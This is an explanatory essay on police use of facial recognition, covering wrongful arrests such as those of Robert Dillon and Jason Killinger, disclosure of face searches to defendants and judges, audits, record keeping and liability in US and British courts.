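In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police gave 100 officers a phone app that searches about one million custody images, according to *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (Crow's Nest, 2026), a newsletter summary of a report in The Independent. Officers in the six-month trial can photograph suspects without their consent, which Big Brother Watch (2026) calls intrusive.

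A handheld search should start from a better picture than a fixed camera provides. But the officer has already decided that the person is worth checking, and there is no operator in a van who might disagree.

The gallery is also much larger than the watchlists in the earlier trials, which held at most about 2,400 people. At the false match rate in the earlier gallery search example, the larger size raises the expected number of wrong candidates from about one in 400 searches to one in every search, so the app needs a much stricter threshold. The phones in Romford had no threshold, and they showed officers a ranked list that included people who had scored too low to trigger an alert in the van.

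The news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had given its agents a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which identifies people from a photograph of their face. The site later reported testimony that the app had returned two different wrong names for one detained woman. A second photograph can expose a mistake if the app returns a different name, but only if the officer keeps both results.

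### From a 93% match to Robert Dillon's arrest

Officers doing a desk search don't have to decide within seconds. For example, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon eight months after the search.

The details come from the complaint that the ACLU of Florida filed for him in June 2026, so they are allegations, without the defendants' explanations. The complaint's quotations from the investigator's notes and the warrant application are firmer than its other claims, because anyone with those documents can check them. It makes some claims "upon information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes them but may not yet be able to prove them.

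On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer used his phone to take two pictures of the surveillance footage, apparently from a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The investigator had the footage, but the ACLU of Florida believes that he sent other agencies these pictures instead, and that a sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office used them for the search.

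On 15 December the investigator received the sergeant's email about the "93% match" and telephoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, but the investigator remained convinced.

Two pieces of evidence should have made him less sure. The restaurant's manager had told him that the man was a "regular customer", but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. An analyst had also searched number plate reader records from the day of the incident and the days either side, and found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county.

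Dillon could have avoided the number plate readers or used another car, so the lack of a plate record does not clear him by itself. If the readers would have caught one of his vehicles on 60% of such trips, finding nothing would cut the odds that he had driven there to 40% of their earlier value. The manager's remark is stronger evidence, because it is very hard to be a regular at a restaurant 300 miles from home.

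On 10 January 2024 the manager picked Dillon's photograph from the array and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had seen the man that night but had been too busy to pay attention to what he said to the girl. Police never showed the girl any photographs. According to the complaint, they never asked McDonald's for mobile ordering records, although the man had apparently ordered his food online.

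The investigation then stopped for six months. On 31 July the investigator applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application repeated the phrase about a 93% match and added that the man the manager had picked was "the same subject identified by" the sergeant using facial recognition. The ACLU of Florida alleges that the application omitted the number plate search, the "regular customer" remark, the distance to Dillon's home, his denial and the poor quality of the pictures.

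A deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

The police department's written policy described search results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to decide identity for themselves. The investigator could say he had done so, because he had looked at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced. The policy had no guidance on how to assess a probe image, what other evidence to find or what to tell a judge.

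### Why a photo array can repeat the match

The warrant application presented the manager's choice as confirmation of the search, but a suspect picked by software is likely to look more like the offender than anyone else in the array, even if he is innocent. Police tend to make this worse by choosing fillers for their resemblance to the suspect, so any resemblance to the offender is indirect.

An invented example shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time, and picks someone half the time when the offender is absent from the array. In a fair array of six, one in six of those mistaken picks falls on an innocent suspect, so the witness picks him about 8% of the time. She is therefore about seven times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty as if he is innocent.

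Now suppose the innocent suspect is a lookalike who attracts three in five of the mistaken choices. The witness picks him 30% of the time, and she would be only twice as likely to pick him if he were guilty. In the earlier search of ten million faces, a randomly chosen candidate had a 4% chance of being the culprit. The witness's choice would raise that to about 24% with a fair array, but to only about 8% with the array built around the lookalike.

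A witness may remember something the camera missed and reject a lookalike, so the ACLU of Florida slightly overstates its case when it argues that a witness's choice of the suspect "merely repeats" the match. The choice carries some weight, but far less than a judge would assume without knowing how police found the suspect.

The ACLU of Florida counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial recognition searches, and reports that a witness picked the wrong person from a photo array in more than half of them. That share does not measure how often witnesses pick a person whom the search wrongly suggested, because police may never make an arrest when the witness rejects that person, and the case then does not enter the count.

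To measure how much a face search weakens a photo array as a test, researchers could stage a theft, search a large gallery with an image of the thief, and put the best innocent lookalike into some witnesses' arrays. Other witnesses would see an innocent person chosen from a verbal description. The researchers would then compare how often the two groups picked the innocent person. They could repeat the experiment with fillers chosen for their likeness to the thief's image, as Wixted and Wells suggest.

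An officer who checks a match by eye can repeat the system's mistake. The complaint describes how officers confirmed wrong matches this way in the cases of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland. Parks had been miles from the crime and had an alibi police could have checked, but he spent ten days in jail.

### What training covers

Even when users receive training, it often fails to deal with these problems. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that only 5% of the FBI agents using facial recognition had completed formal training. This figure measures only attendance, so it does not show what those agents learned or whether they compared faces any better afterwards.

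The search in Dillon's case ran on FACES, a system that the Pinellas County sheriff operates for agencies across Florida. According to its training materials, poor images make results less reliable. But the ACLU of Florida alleges that the materials set no minimum image quality and no procedure for deciding whether a result is a match, leaving that decision to the user. The investigator received the result by email and never used the system himself, so training for people who run searches might not have reached him.

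Many operators in the British trials had formal or informal training beforehand, but in South Wales the training did not stop the scores from influencing them.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office audited five police forces that use facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff using Facial Recognition Technology*. The forces accepted all of them at least in part.

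### Why the known cases give no error rate

The 15 American cases show how a wrong match can pass several checks, but not how often this happens. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year. Dividing 15 by a number like that would give a misleadingly low error rate, because most searches do not lead to an arrest and the 15 are only the wrongful arrests that became public.

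Wrongful arrests that follow a mistaken match can take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, arrested in June 2021, and the press reported it in April 2026. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. The count of such arrests for the past few years is therefore probably incomplete. Some people may never learn that a search led police to them, and an innocent person who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence is unlikely to be counted.

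The public record is consistent with very different rates of wrongful arrest after facial recognition searches, depending on what share of wrongful arrests become public. Suppose 10,000 arrests have followed such searches. If one wrongful arrest in five becomes public, 15 known cases would mean 75 in all, or 0.75% of the arrests. If only one in 100 does, they would mean 1,500, or 15%.

Cases where officers correctly reject a wrong candidate are missing too. Unless a force logs the candidates its officers reject, nobody can work out what proportion of wrong candidates they catch.

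A count of zero can be just as hard to interpret. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, the software engineer wrongly accused of a burglary, at his home in Southampton. Police arrested him two months after British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database.

A force could estimate its error rate by taking a random sample of arrests that began with a search and having outside investigators look for evidence unrelated to the person's face, such as DNA or phone locations. If they checked 1,000 arrests and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3%. Some files would contain no such evidence, and the investigators would have to report those as unresolved rather than correct.

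## Whether the records are made, kept and disclosed

Outside investigators could check a sample of arrests in this way only if the files showed which arrests began with a face search, and many files do not. Police may never record the search, may delete the record, or may keep it without telling the defence. Even when a record is complete, somebody has to examine it before any error can be corrected.

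### What officers record at the time

| What a reviewer needs | What they can check with it | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe image and every edited copy | Whether the likeness comes from the face or the editing | Police keep only a crop or a poor copy |
| Program, version and threshold | Which published error rates apply | The investigator receives only a name |
| Full candidate list with scores and ranks | Who else resembled the probe image, and how closely | The user forwards only the chosen face |
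| The user's reasons | Whether the named features really match | Most American jurisdictions do not require any |
| Rejected candidates and failed searches | How many attempts the match took | Police file only the search that succeeded |

Even when a candidate list is kept, a reviewer may still have to guess what happened in the search. Writing for the New Jersey Supreme Court in *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) describes an example. Prosecutors have charged Miles with murdering Ahmad McPherson, who was shot in Jersey City in June 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage recorded about two blocks away and recognised a man known as "Fat Daddy". An officer downloaded the man's Instagram profile picture and ran it through a face recognition system for New Jersey and New York. His report recorded "a positive match" for Miles.

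The four pages of results that prosecutors later handed over appear to come from two searches, each of which returned ten candidates. In one search, five photographs of Miles ranked first to fifth. In the other, he ranked eighth. The officer may have used a different picture, an edited copy or different settings, but the pages do not show why the rankings differ. A file containing only one of the searches would make the match look either very strong or weak, depending on which was kept. Prosecutors asked the state police for their records, but the agency found nothing under Miles's name or the case number. The public defender's office told the court that it was "very unclear" where the results had come from.

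Failed searches can matter too. After an armed robbery at a New Jersey phone shop in November 2019, the state's own system returned no match for a poor surveillance picture. New York Police Department analysts then ran a search and offered Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, according to *NJ Court Says Defendant Entitled to Detailed Discovery*, an account by the American privacy group EPIC.

The first search's failure to find Arteaga is evidence that he was not the robber only if New Jersey had his photograph. Suppose it did, and its software would have found him 70% of the time if he was the robber. The failure would then cut the odds that he was the robber to about 30% of their earlier value. If his photograph was only in New York's gallery, the failure is not evidence either way. His lawyer would need a record of both searches and both galleries to know which case applies.

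Police can sometimes recover part of a missing record from another source, such as the body camera footage in Jason Killinger's case, but this depends on luck, since few desk searches are filmed.

### Deleting faces and measuring errors

Keeping a full record has a drawback for the people in it. In Miles's case, the murder file includes lists with photographs of people who may have no connection with the shooting.

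Live cameras create the conflict on a larger scale. If British Transport Police officers stop a man by mistake and he complains six weeks later, a reviewer may have only the log entry, because the force normally deletes face data within 24 hours and footage within 31 days.

The Court of Appeal dealt with this conflict in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man who objected to the force's live cameras. A police witness had used the record of alerts to argue that the software was not biased. The judges replied that the witness could not know the race or sex of everyone scanned, because the system had deleted nearly all of that data almost immediately. They accepted that the force could not have this information, since the deletion was a safeguard.

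The supplier had refused to reveal details of how the software was trained, citing commercial confidentiality, but the judges held that the force still had its own legal duty to look into possible bias. They also held that having an officer check each alert did not fulfil that duty, because people make mistakes too. This was one of their grounds for ruling the force's use of the cameras unlawful.

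Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in London were for Black people. The false alert rate for Black people was therefore four times everyone else's if they made up half the faces scanned, but the same if they made up 80%. Without the deleted data on the make-up of the crowd, nobody can tell which is closer to the truth.

Before a force deletes its footage, staff could draw a random sample of a few thousand faces, note each person's apparent sex and ethnicity, and keep only the totals. These judgements are crude, and some people would reasonably object to officials sorting them by race from a video, but the force would keep nothing about any individual.

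To measure how many wanted people the cameras miss, a force needs volunteers who agree to go on the watchlist and walk past, or a laboratory test with known faces. Counting the crowd would not reveal this. The volunteer and laboratory tests measure errors without storing strangers' data, although volunteers may be easier to recognise than a man with his hood up who is avoiding the police.

The conflict is easier to manage for desk searches, because the candidates' photographs are usually already in police files. A force could seal the candidate list so that investigators see only the accepted match, while auditors or a court can open the rest. This limits who sees the innocent candidates but keeps the evidence of how police chose the match.

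### Willie Lynch and the other candidates

In 2015 two undercover detectives in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man they knew only as Midnight. One photographed him with a phone while pretending to make a call. They did not arrest him. They later sent the pictures to a crime analyst, who searched the FACES system.

Willie Lynch was the first candidate listed, with one star beside his photograph. The analyst later testified that she did not know how many stars a candidate could have. She sent the detectives Lynch's photograph and criminal history, and they identified him as the seller without seeing any other faces. A reviewer therefore can't tell how much they relied on their memory of the seller and how much on being shown a single photograph or knowing Lynch's record.

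Lynch said that police had the wrong man and asked for the other candidates' photographs, but the courts refused. A jury convicted him, and he received eight years in prison. A Florida appeal court upheld the conviction in 2018, reasoning that Lynch could not show that the other candidates looked like him, or therefore that their photographs would have helped him. Lynch had never seen the photographs, so he had little way to show what the court required.

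The judges made a better point when they noted that jurors could compare the detectives' pictures with Lynch himself. But as in Bogie's case, those jurors had already heard two officers name him.

Goldberg (2021), in *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?*, examines the case under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). In that decision, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment. A close lookalike on the candidate list could be such evidence, but the prosecutor decides first whether it is material, and may never have seen the list either.

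### How often defendants hear of a search

Lynch knew that police had used the software. For *Police Seldom Disclose Use of Facial Recognition Despite False Arrests* (2024), Douglas MacMillan and colleagues at the Washington Post investigated how many defendants did not know, using records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that they obtained from police in 15 states. They report that authorities "routinely failed to inform defendants" of the searches, in a passage quoted in the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Some officers wrote only that they had identified a suspect through "investigative means".

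In January 2025 the newspaper followed this with *Arrested by AI*. It found that 15 of the 23 police departments with detailed enough records had arrested people after a software match without finding independent evidence against them. Both investigations depended on departments that released their records, so neither can give a national rate. They show that a search can lead to an arrest without appearing in the papers the defendant receives.

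### Arteaga's list of thirteen items

Arteaga learned of the search that led to him. His lawyer asked for 13 items, including the original and edited probe images, the software's name, version, source code and error rates, the candidate list with scores, and the analyst's notes and qualifications. The trial judge refused the request in May 2022. In June 2023 a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to produce all 13 items.

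The New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police (2025) thinks the court went too far, partly because two witnesses had picked Arteaga from photo arrays. But one of them, the shop's manager, had seen only the surveillance footage that the software had also searched, so her choice added less than that of the clerk, who had been in the shop. Police had also built the arrays around the software's candidate.

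Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) describes how little the ruling helped Arteaga. A judge had ordered him to stay in jail until his trial, and he eventually pleaded guilty, so no jury heard an expert examine the search. A right to see the record helps a defendant much less if he must wait in jail for years to use it.

### Whether police must disclose a lead

Police and prosecutors have a serious argument for telling the defence less. A search that only suggested a name, they can say, is like a tip. The prosecution must still prove its case with other evidence, which the defence can attack. A detective may follow dozens of leads in a murder case, and the US Supreme Court held in 1972 that prosecutors need not give the defence a complete account of all police work. New Jersey lets police protect an informant's name in many cases.

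Prosecutors in Miles's case argued along these lines, calling the search an "investigatory tool" that they would not use at trial and saying that the informant's information would have led police to Miles anyway. The police chiefs added that small departments may be unable to produce source code and other material that belongs to a software company. They wanted defendants to receive such material only after showing that the search had created an intolerable risk of a suggestive identification.

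The comparison with a tip is weaker than it looks, because police withhold an informant's name largely to protect the informant from harm, and a candidate list needs no such protection. The trial evidence may also have resulted from the search. After the search produced Miles's name, police showed the informant his mugshot and apparently nobody else's. They then interviewed Miles's sister and former girlfriend, who both recognised him in pictures taken about 90 minutes before the shooting but did not identify him as the gunman.

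The chiefs' test would also leave some defendants in Lynch's position. A lawyer who wants to show that a search was suggestive needs to know which pictures were entered and which faces the search returned. General test results cannot replace these details, and EPIC (2025) argued in its brief that each search carries a unique risk of error.

By the time the case reached the state's highest court, the two sides disagreed more about the source code than about the candidate list. The state's attorney general accepted that prosecutors should disclose which image police used and which matches they found. The chiefs agreed that a defendant could seek evidence about how police had used the software. The State of New Jersey (2026) said it had already given Miles the officer's report, the Instagram picture and the candidate list.

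In June 2026, five years after the shooting, all seven justices ruled that this was not enough. Fasciale wrote that prosecutors must identify the software, its version, its developer, the gallery and the operator, and disclose published information about the software's error rates. They must also produce the original and edited probe images and the photographs that matched. Miles could use this material to challenge the witnesses' identifications, question the detectives, or argue that another candidate was the man police wanted. The justices rejected an automatic right to all 13 of Arteaga's items, but said the basic information they had listed would usually be the minimum for a fair trial. The ruling binds only New Jersey's courts.

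Miles did not get the source code, though he may ask again if he can show a particular need for it. His lawyer had told the court, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case." That doubt was probably justified, because the scores come from a trained network and reading the code would not explain why Miles came eighth. For the same reason, the list Arteaga requested of the facial measurements the program used may not exist. An expert could learn more by running the same version of the program on pictures of known people that are as clear as the one police used.

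### The Cleveland search warrant

A judge considering a search warrant depends on the police even more than a defendant does, because no defence lawyer is there to ask what they left out. The application in Robert Dillon's case at least mentioned facial recognition, but the Cleveland detective who applied to search Qeyeon Tolbert's flat did not mention it.

On 14 February 2024 a street camera filmed a man shooting another man twice. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the footage was too unclear to identify the gunman. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera nearby saw a man going to a shop. His build, hairstyle, clothes and walk were similar to the gunman's. They sent stills from the shop's camera to a regional intelligence centre, which searched them with Clearview AI, a program that compares faces with billions of pictures from the internet. The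 search returned eight photographs, two of which showed Tolbert.

The centre emailed that Tolbert was a "likely match". The detective told the judge that police had "received an identification" and that the man was on parole at the flat. He did not mention the software, the other people on the list, or a printed warning that results were only investigative leads. The judge signed the warrant the same day. In the flat, police found Tolbert, a pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit, and prosecutors charged him with murder.

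The search may well have identified the right shopper. Detectives compared the stills with other pictures of Tolbert, and they had seen the man go in and out of the building. But even a perfect match would show only who went to the shop. The link between the shopper and the gunman rested on build, hair, clothes and walk. The application said that the "suspect" had been identified from "recovered surveillance video", and Tolbert's lawyers objected that it did not make clear which video. A judge could easily have thought that somebody had recognised the gunman's face.

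The courts have gone back and forth since:

- In January 2025 the trial judge excluded everything police had found, comparing the search to an anonymous informant.
- In September 2025 an appeal court reversed this. Judge Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, explained that the trial judge had not decided whether the detective made false statements deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of the application justified a search. Her court did not decide whether he should have disclosed the software.
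- On 6 January 2026 the trial judge found that the application contained deliberately or recklessly false statements and that the rest of it was too weak. He excluded the evidence again.

Prosecutors appealed three days later, and the appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026). They argue that the detective misled nobody and that the application justified the search. The application did describe the gunman returning to the scene and then running towards Tolbert's building. The judges could accept this argument and allow the evidence without approving of the omission.

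The warning on the results may have made disclosure less likely. It described them as leads and told officers not to share them outside their agency or use them as evidence in "any court filing". The trial judge decided that a warrant application is a court filing. An officer who followed the warning literally could not have relied on the search in the application or told the judge about it. A better notice would tell officers to disclose the search and explain its limits.

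Even the copy that reached the court was of little use for checking the match. The ACLU describes the images in the record as an extremely low-quality photocopy, which makes it hard to judge how clear the originals were. Sending the defence a printout is therefore not enough, because an examiner needs the original digital file.

### Whether audits correct mistakes

Most searches never lead to a trial, so only an audit could catch many of the mistakes in them. According to Hoodline, the intelligence centre that handled Tolbert's stills ran 975 searches in about six months for some 158 police departments. Middleburg Heights, a suburb of about 15,000 people, logged 1,377 searches in 2025, and one search in a shoplifting case produced 284 leads.

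An audit is often a check for misuse, such as an officer searching for a former girlfriend. It would not catch a search in which an honest officer accepted the wrong man as a match. Even checks for misuse were rare in the United States a decade ago. *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 study by Clare Garvie and colleagues, found that only nine of 52 agencies claimed to log and audit searches for misuse, and only one, the Michigan State Police, could document a working system.

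The reviews by Britain's data protection regulator and police inspectors can improve later searches, and the inspectors' finding about blurred pictures helps identify matches that should be rechecked. But neither the regulator nor the inspectors appear to have published how many wrong matches they found and corrected in past cases.

New Orleans comes closer to measuring the accuracy of decisions, because the city requires police to report on their searches. Politico's reporters reviewed the 19 requests that police made between October 2022 and August 2023. Police completed 15 searches, of which nine produced no match. Three of the six matches turned out to be wrong. Six matches are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the reporters could follow each search to its outcome, which a log that ends when the user clicks "match" does not allow.

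A useful audit would apply blind verification to a random sample of past decisions, both accepted and rejected, using the original images. If the second examiner disagreed with 30 of 200 accepted matches, investigators would have to look for evidence unrelated to the face to find out who was right. They should also check some of the 170 matches on which both examiners agreed.

To correct a mistake, somebody also has to tell the investigator, the prosecutor and the person police wrongly matched. The search log therefore needs a case number that leads to the arrest file. The New Jersey state police searched their system for Miles's name and case number and found neither.

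## Who answers for a wrong identification

A reviewer who finds a mistaken identification may have no power to correct it or to hold anyone responsible. Police in Reno, Nevada, took Jason Killinger to jail, and within hours fingerprints showed that they had arrested the wrong man, but the city was still prosecuting him seven weeks later.

### Jason Killinger and the "100 percent match"

Killinger drives lorries for UPS. On the night of 16 September 2023 he was playing craps at the Peppermill, a Reno casino where he was a regular. The casino's face recognition software matched him with a man known in court papers as M.E., whom the casino had barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises. A guard greeted Killinger as "Mike", looked at his driving licence and apologised. Moments later, guards surrounded and handcuffed him.

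This account comes from the *Complaint* (2025) that Killinger's lawyer, Terri Keyser-Cooper, filed against the arresting officer, Richard Jager. It gives only Killinger's side, but it quotes Jager's body camera footage with times to the second, so anyone who has the footage can check the quotations.

The guards told Jager that the software had found a "100 percent match". Jager had Killinger's licence and a copy of M.E.'s, and a records check showed that both were valid and that neither man had ever been arrested. The photographs looked very alike. But M.E. was five years older and 50 pounds lighter, and his eyes were hazel while Killinger's were blue. M.E. also had no permits to drive tankers or triple trailers. Killinger asked Jager to compare the permits. Jager confirmed the difference but did not change his mind. He told his supervisor he had "a feeling" that Killinger had a "hookup"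 at the motor vehicle department and held two licences in different names.

For that to be true, one man would have had to obtain two genuine licences by showing identity documents in person under two names. A lookalike was a much simpler explanation, since a casino that scans thousands of faces will eventually find one. Jager considered this, telling Killinger that he might have a "doppelganger" and the jail staff that he "kinda" believed Killinger. But he also said that such systems were usually "pretty good", and that the computer "makes the same determinations that my feeble human brain does".

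Jager treated his own comparison as a second opinion that agreed with the software's, although he had heard the software's result before he compared the photographs. The footage can't show what he would have decided without hearing that result, because the two men did look alike.

Jager said that trespassers normally received a citation, a written order to appear in court, but that he could not give one to a man he could not identify. He booked Killinger into jail as "John Doe" so that staff could take his fingerprints. Killinger offered to show him a payslip from his car, but Jager replied that only fingerprints would settle who he was. Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody. The next day a doctor diagnosed strained shoulders and bruised wrists from nearly four hours in handcuffs.

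### An arrest report that assumed the match was right

Jager wrote in the arrest report that Killinger had given casino security "conflicting identification" and had identified himself as M.E. in March. According to the complaint, every document Killinger had with him was in his own name. His identification conflicted only if he was also M.E., which was in doubt. A prosecutor who read the report without watching the footage could easily have thought Killinger had been caught using two identities.

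Killinger accuses Jager of fabricating evidence. The footage helps Killinger because it shows which documents he produced and which he offered to fetch. It may also help Jager, who told his supervisor much the same story before writing it down and so may have believed it. Without the footage, a court would have had to choose between Jager's report and Killinger's word.

The case continued after the fingerprint result was added to the file. Jail staff replaced "John Doe" with Killinger's name, and the city then prosecuted Killinger for trespassing, although the casino had never barred anyone named Killinger. At a hearing on 9 November, a prosecutor would not agree to drop the charge permanently because the police fraud unit was still investigating. Killinger had paid a lawyer about $1,800 by the time the case was dismissed.

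A detective has since testified to being told not to write a report. When a report is missing for that reason, a reviewer cannot tell from the file whether somebody suppressed the work or nobody did it.

Jager testified that Reno police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The department had no policy on facial recognition. Filings by the city's lawyers suggest that officers considered the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help identify suspects. This Is Reno (2026), a local news outlet, reports that Jager apologised and acknowledged that he had received no training in facial recognition. He has since attended a training session and admitted that he would not make the same decision again.

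He had said on camera that police had used such systems to catch murder suspects, but it took a lawsuit and more than two years to get the practice described under oath.

### Probable cause and qualified immunity

An American police officer needs probable cause to arrest somebody, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to think there was a fair probability that the suspect had committed a crime. This standard is much lower than proof at trial, and judges apply it to what the officer knew at the time, so police can lawfully arrest an innocent person.

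An officer who lacked probable cause may still not have to pay damages. A doctrine called qualified immunity protects individual officials unless they violated a "clearly established" right, and judges usually look for an earlier decision on similar facts. Supporters of the doctrine argue that officers who have to act quickly shouldn't have to pay damages for breaking a rule that no court had yet spelled out.

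In *Qualified immunity*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Cushing sides with the critics. He quotes the appeals judge Don Willett, who complained that plaintiffs "must produce precedent even as fewer courts are producing precedent". A judge can grant immunity without deciding whether the officer broke the law, which leaves the next plaintiff with no precedent either. People wrongly arrested because of a new technology are especially likely to face this problem.

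Cities do not have qualified immunity. But under federal civil rights law, a city is not liable merely because it employed the officer. The plaintiff must show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train its officers caused the violation.

### Woodruff, Killinger and Osorio

In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking, and she spent 10 hours in jail. Police had run video from a petrol station through face recognition software and put a photograph of Woodruff in a photo lineup, from which the victim picked her. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy dismissed the claim against the officer who prepared the warrant, though she called the arrest troubling, according to the Associated Press's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. Levy found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable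 cause. The officer had not immediately known of any evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Her lawyer said he would appeal.

In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du gave Jager immunity for arresting Killinger but allowed Killinger to add the city of Reno as a defendant. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino Arrest* reports that Killinger is still suing Jager for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence. Burt's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have since begun supporting him.

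A Kentucky detective who is being sued over an arrest has not received immunity so far. Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He alleges that Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, identified him solely from a face recognition match. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the lawsuit go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

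| Case | What the officer had besides the match | Known evidence against the match | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodruff | The victim's choice from a photo array | None that ruled her out as an accomplice, the judge found | Claim against the officer dismissed |
| Killinger | His own view that the photographs looked alike | A valid licence in another name, with different physical details | Officer immune for the arrest; city added |
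| Osorio | Nothing, according to the plaintiff | None reported; the alibi emerged later | Immunity refused for now |

The victim's choice of Woodruff from the photo array probably did most to protect the Detroit officer from liability. That choice was weaker evidence than it seemed, since Woodruff was in the array because of a software match. But many officers would take it as confirmation of the match, and probable cause depends on what a reasonable officer would have concluded.

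It is harder to explain why Jager received immunity and Kilmer did not. Jager knew of more evidence against his match, because Killinger was sitting in front of him with a valid licence. One difference is the stage each case had reached. Kilmer asked for the lawsuit to be dismissed at the start, when a judge normally assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so he could still win once both sides have produced evidence. Du ruled after Jager had testified. Jager also told Killinger he was under arrest within half an hour of reaching him, whereas Kilmer applied for a warrant and could have described the match to the judge reviewing it in as much detail as he liked.

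Immunity does not mean that Jager's arrest was lawful, and Meredith's ruling does not mean that Kilmer broke the law. Other judges don't have to follow that ruling, so an appeal court decision would do more to settle what officers must do.

Meredith's principle could also be easy to satisfy. Jager thought he had corroborated the casino's match by looking at the photographs himself. If judges accept that as corroboration, officers will nearly always be able to supply it, because the software returns people who look alike. The principle will protect innocent people only if judges insist on evidence that does not depend on the face.

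### What a written policy is worth in court

Osorio alleges in his lawsuit that Florence police had a policy allowing officers to treat matches only as leads. If so, the policy did not prevent his arrest, but it may help him show that Kilmer knew a match alone was not enough for an arrest. Reno had no policy for Jager to violate. It could have adopted the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance's template, under which results are advisory and do not establish probable cause without further investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*.

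Having no rules should not make a force safer from lawsuits. The claim against Reno reduces the danger that it will, because a plaintiff can argue that the absence of rules and training caused the arrest. The city's liability now comes down to training (Burt, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, 2026). Killinger's lawyers will generally have to show more than one badly prepared officer. They need evidence that the city knew, or should obviously have known, that untrained officers would violate people's rights. Jager's testimony about the custom helps them, as does his remark that he would decide differently after training, which suggests that training could have prevented the arrest.

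Some police policies are worded to limit their use in court. A template from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that a proven violation "can only form the basis for internal discipline and/or criminal charges". This wording can't exempt a city from the Constitution. But breaking a department's policy doesn't automatically violate the Constitution, so a person wrongly arrested in breach of a good policy may be unable to sue anyone successfully. It is then up to the force to discipline its officer.

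### The Williams settlement

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him overnight before showing him two pictures from a shop's surveillance footage. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) opens with a passage that quotes his reply, "No, this is not me." His lawsuit ended in 2024 with a $300,000 payment and an agreement to change how the police use facial recognition.

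The agreement's training and audit terms matter more for correcting past mistakes than its limits on arrests and photo arrays, which get most of the attention. Detroit agreed to train officers on the risks of facial recognition, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit every case since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years.

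An audit of that kind can help people who never sued, including some who never learned that police had used the software. Awarding damages to Williams alone would have left their cases unreviewed. However, an audit cannot find searches that nobody recorded.

The agreement came more than four years after Williams's arrest. In the meantime, the same department arrested Woodruff, even though his case had been national news since 2020. Under the new rules, police could not have arrested her based only on the search and the victim's choice. Levy's ruling suggests that the Constitution, as courts currently apply it, did not give her that protection.

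Payments for wrongful arrests give a large city little reason to change by themselves. If one wrongful arrest in ten led to a payment of $300,000, each arrest would cost the city $30,000 on average, and the payment might come years after the officers and chiefs responsible had left.

### Shaun Thompson and the British courts

British police have no equivalent of qualified immunity. In England and Wales, an officer who arrests somebody without a warrant must have reasonable grounds to suspect them, and the chief officer of the force is legally liable for officers' unlawful conduct on duty. An innocent person arrested after a search can therefore sue the force without proving that it had a bad policy or working out which of several officers was most to blame. But reasonable suspicion is a low standard, and a force can meet it even when the match is wrong.

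London officers stopped Shaun Thompson after a live camera misidentified him as his brother. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in the High Court, arguing that it gave the force too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras. The defendant was the force's commissioner, not the officers who had threatened Thompson with arrest. In a challenge of this kind, judges mainly consider whether a public body has acted within the law, not how individual officers behaved, so a policy can be found lawful even if officers treated somebody badly.

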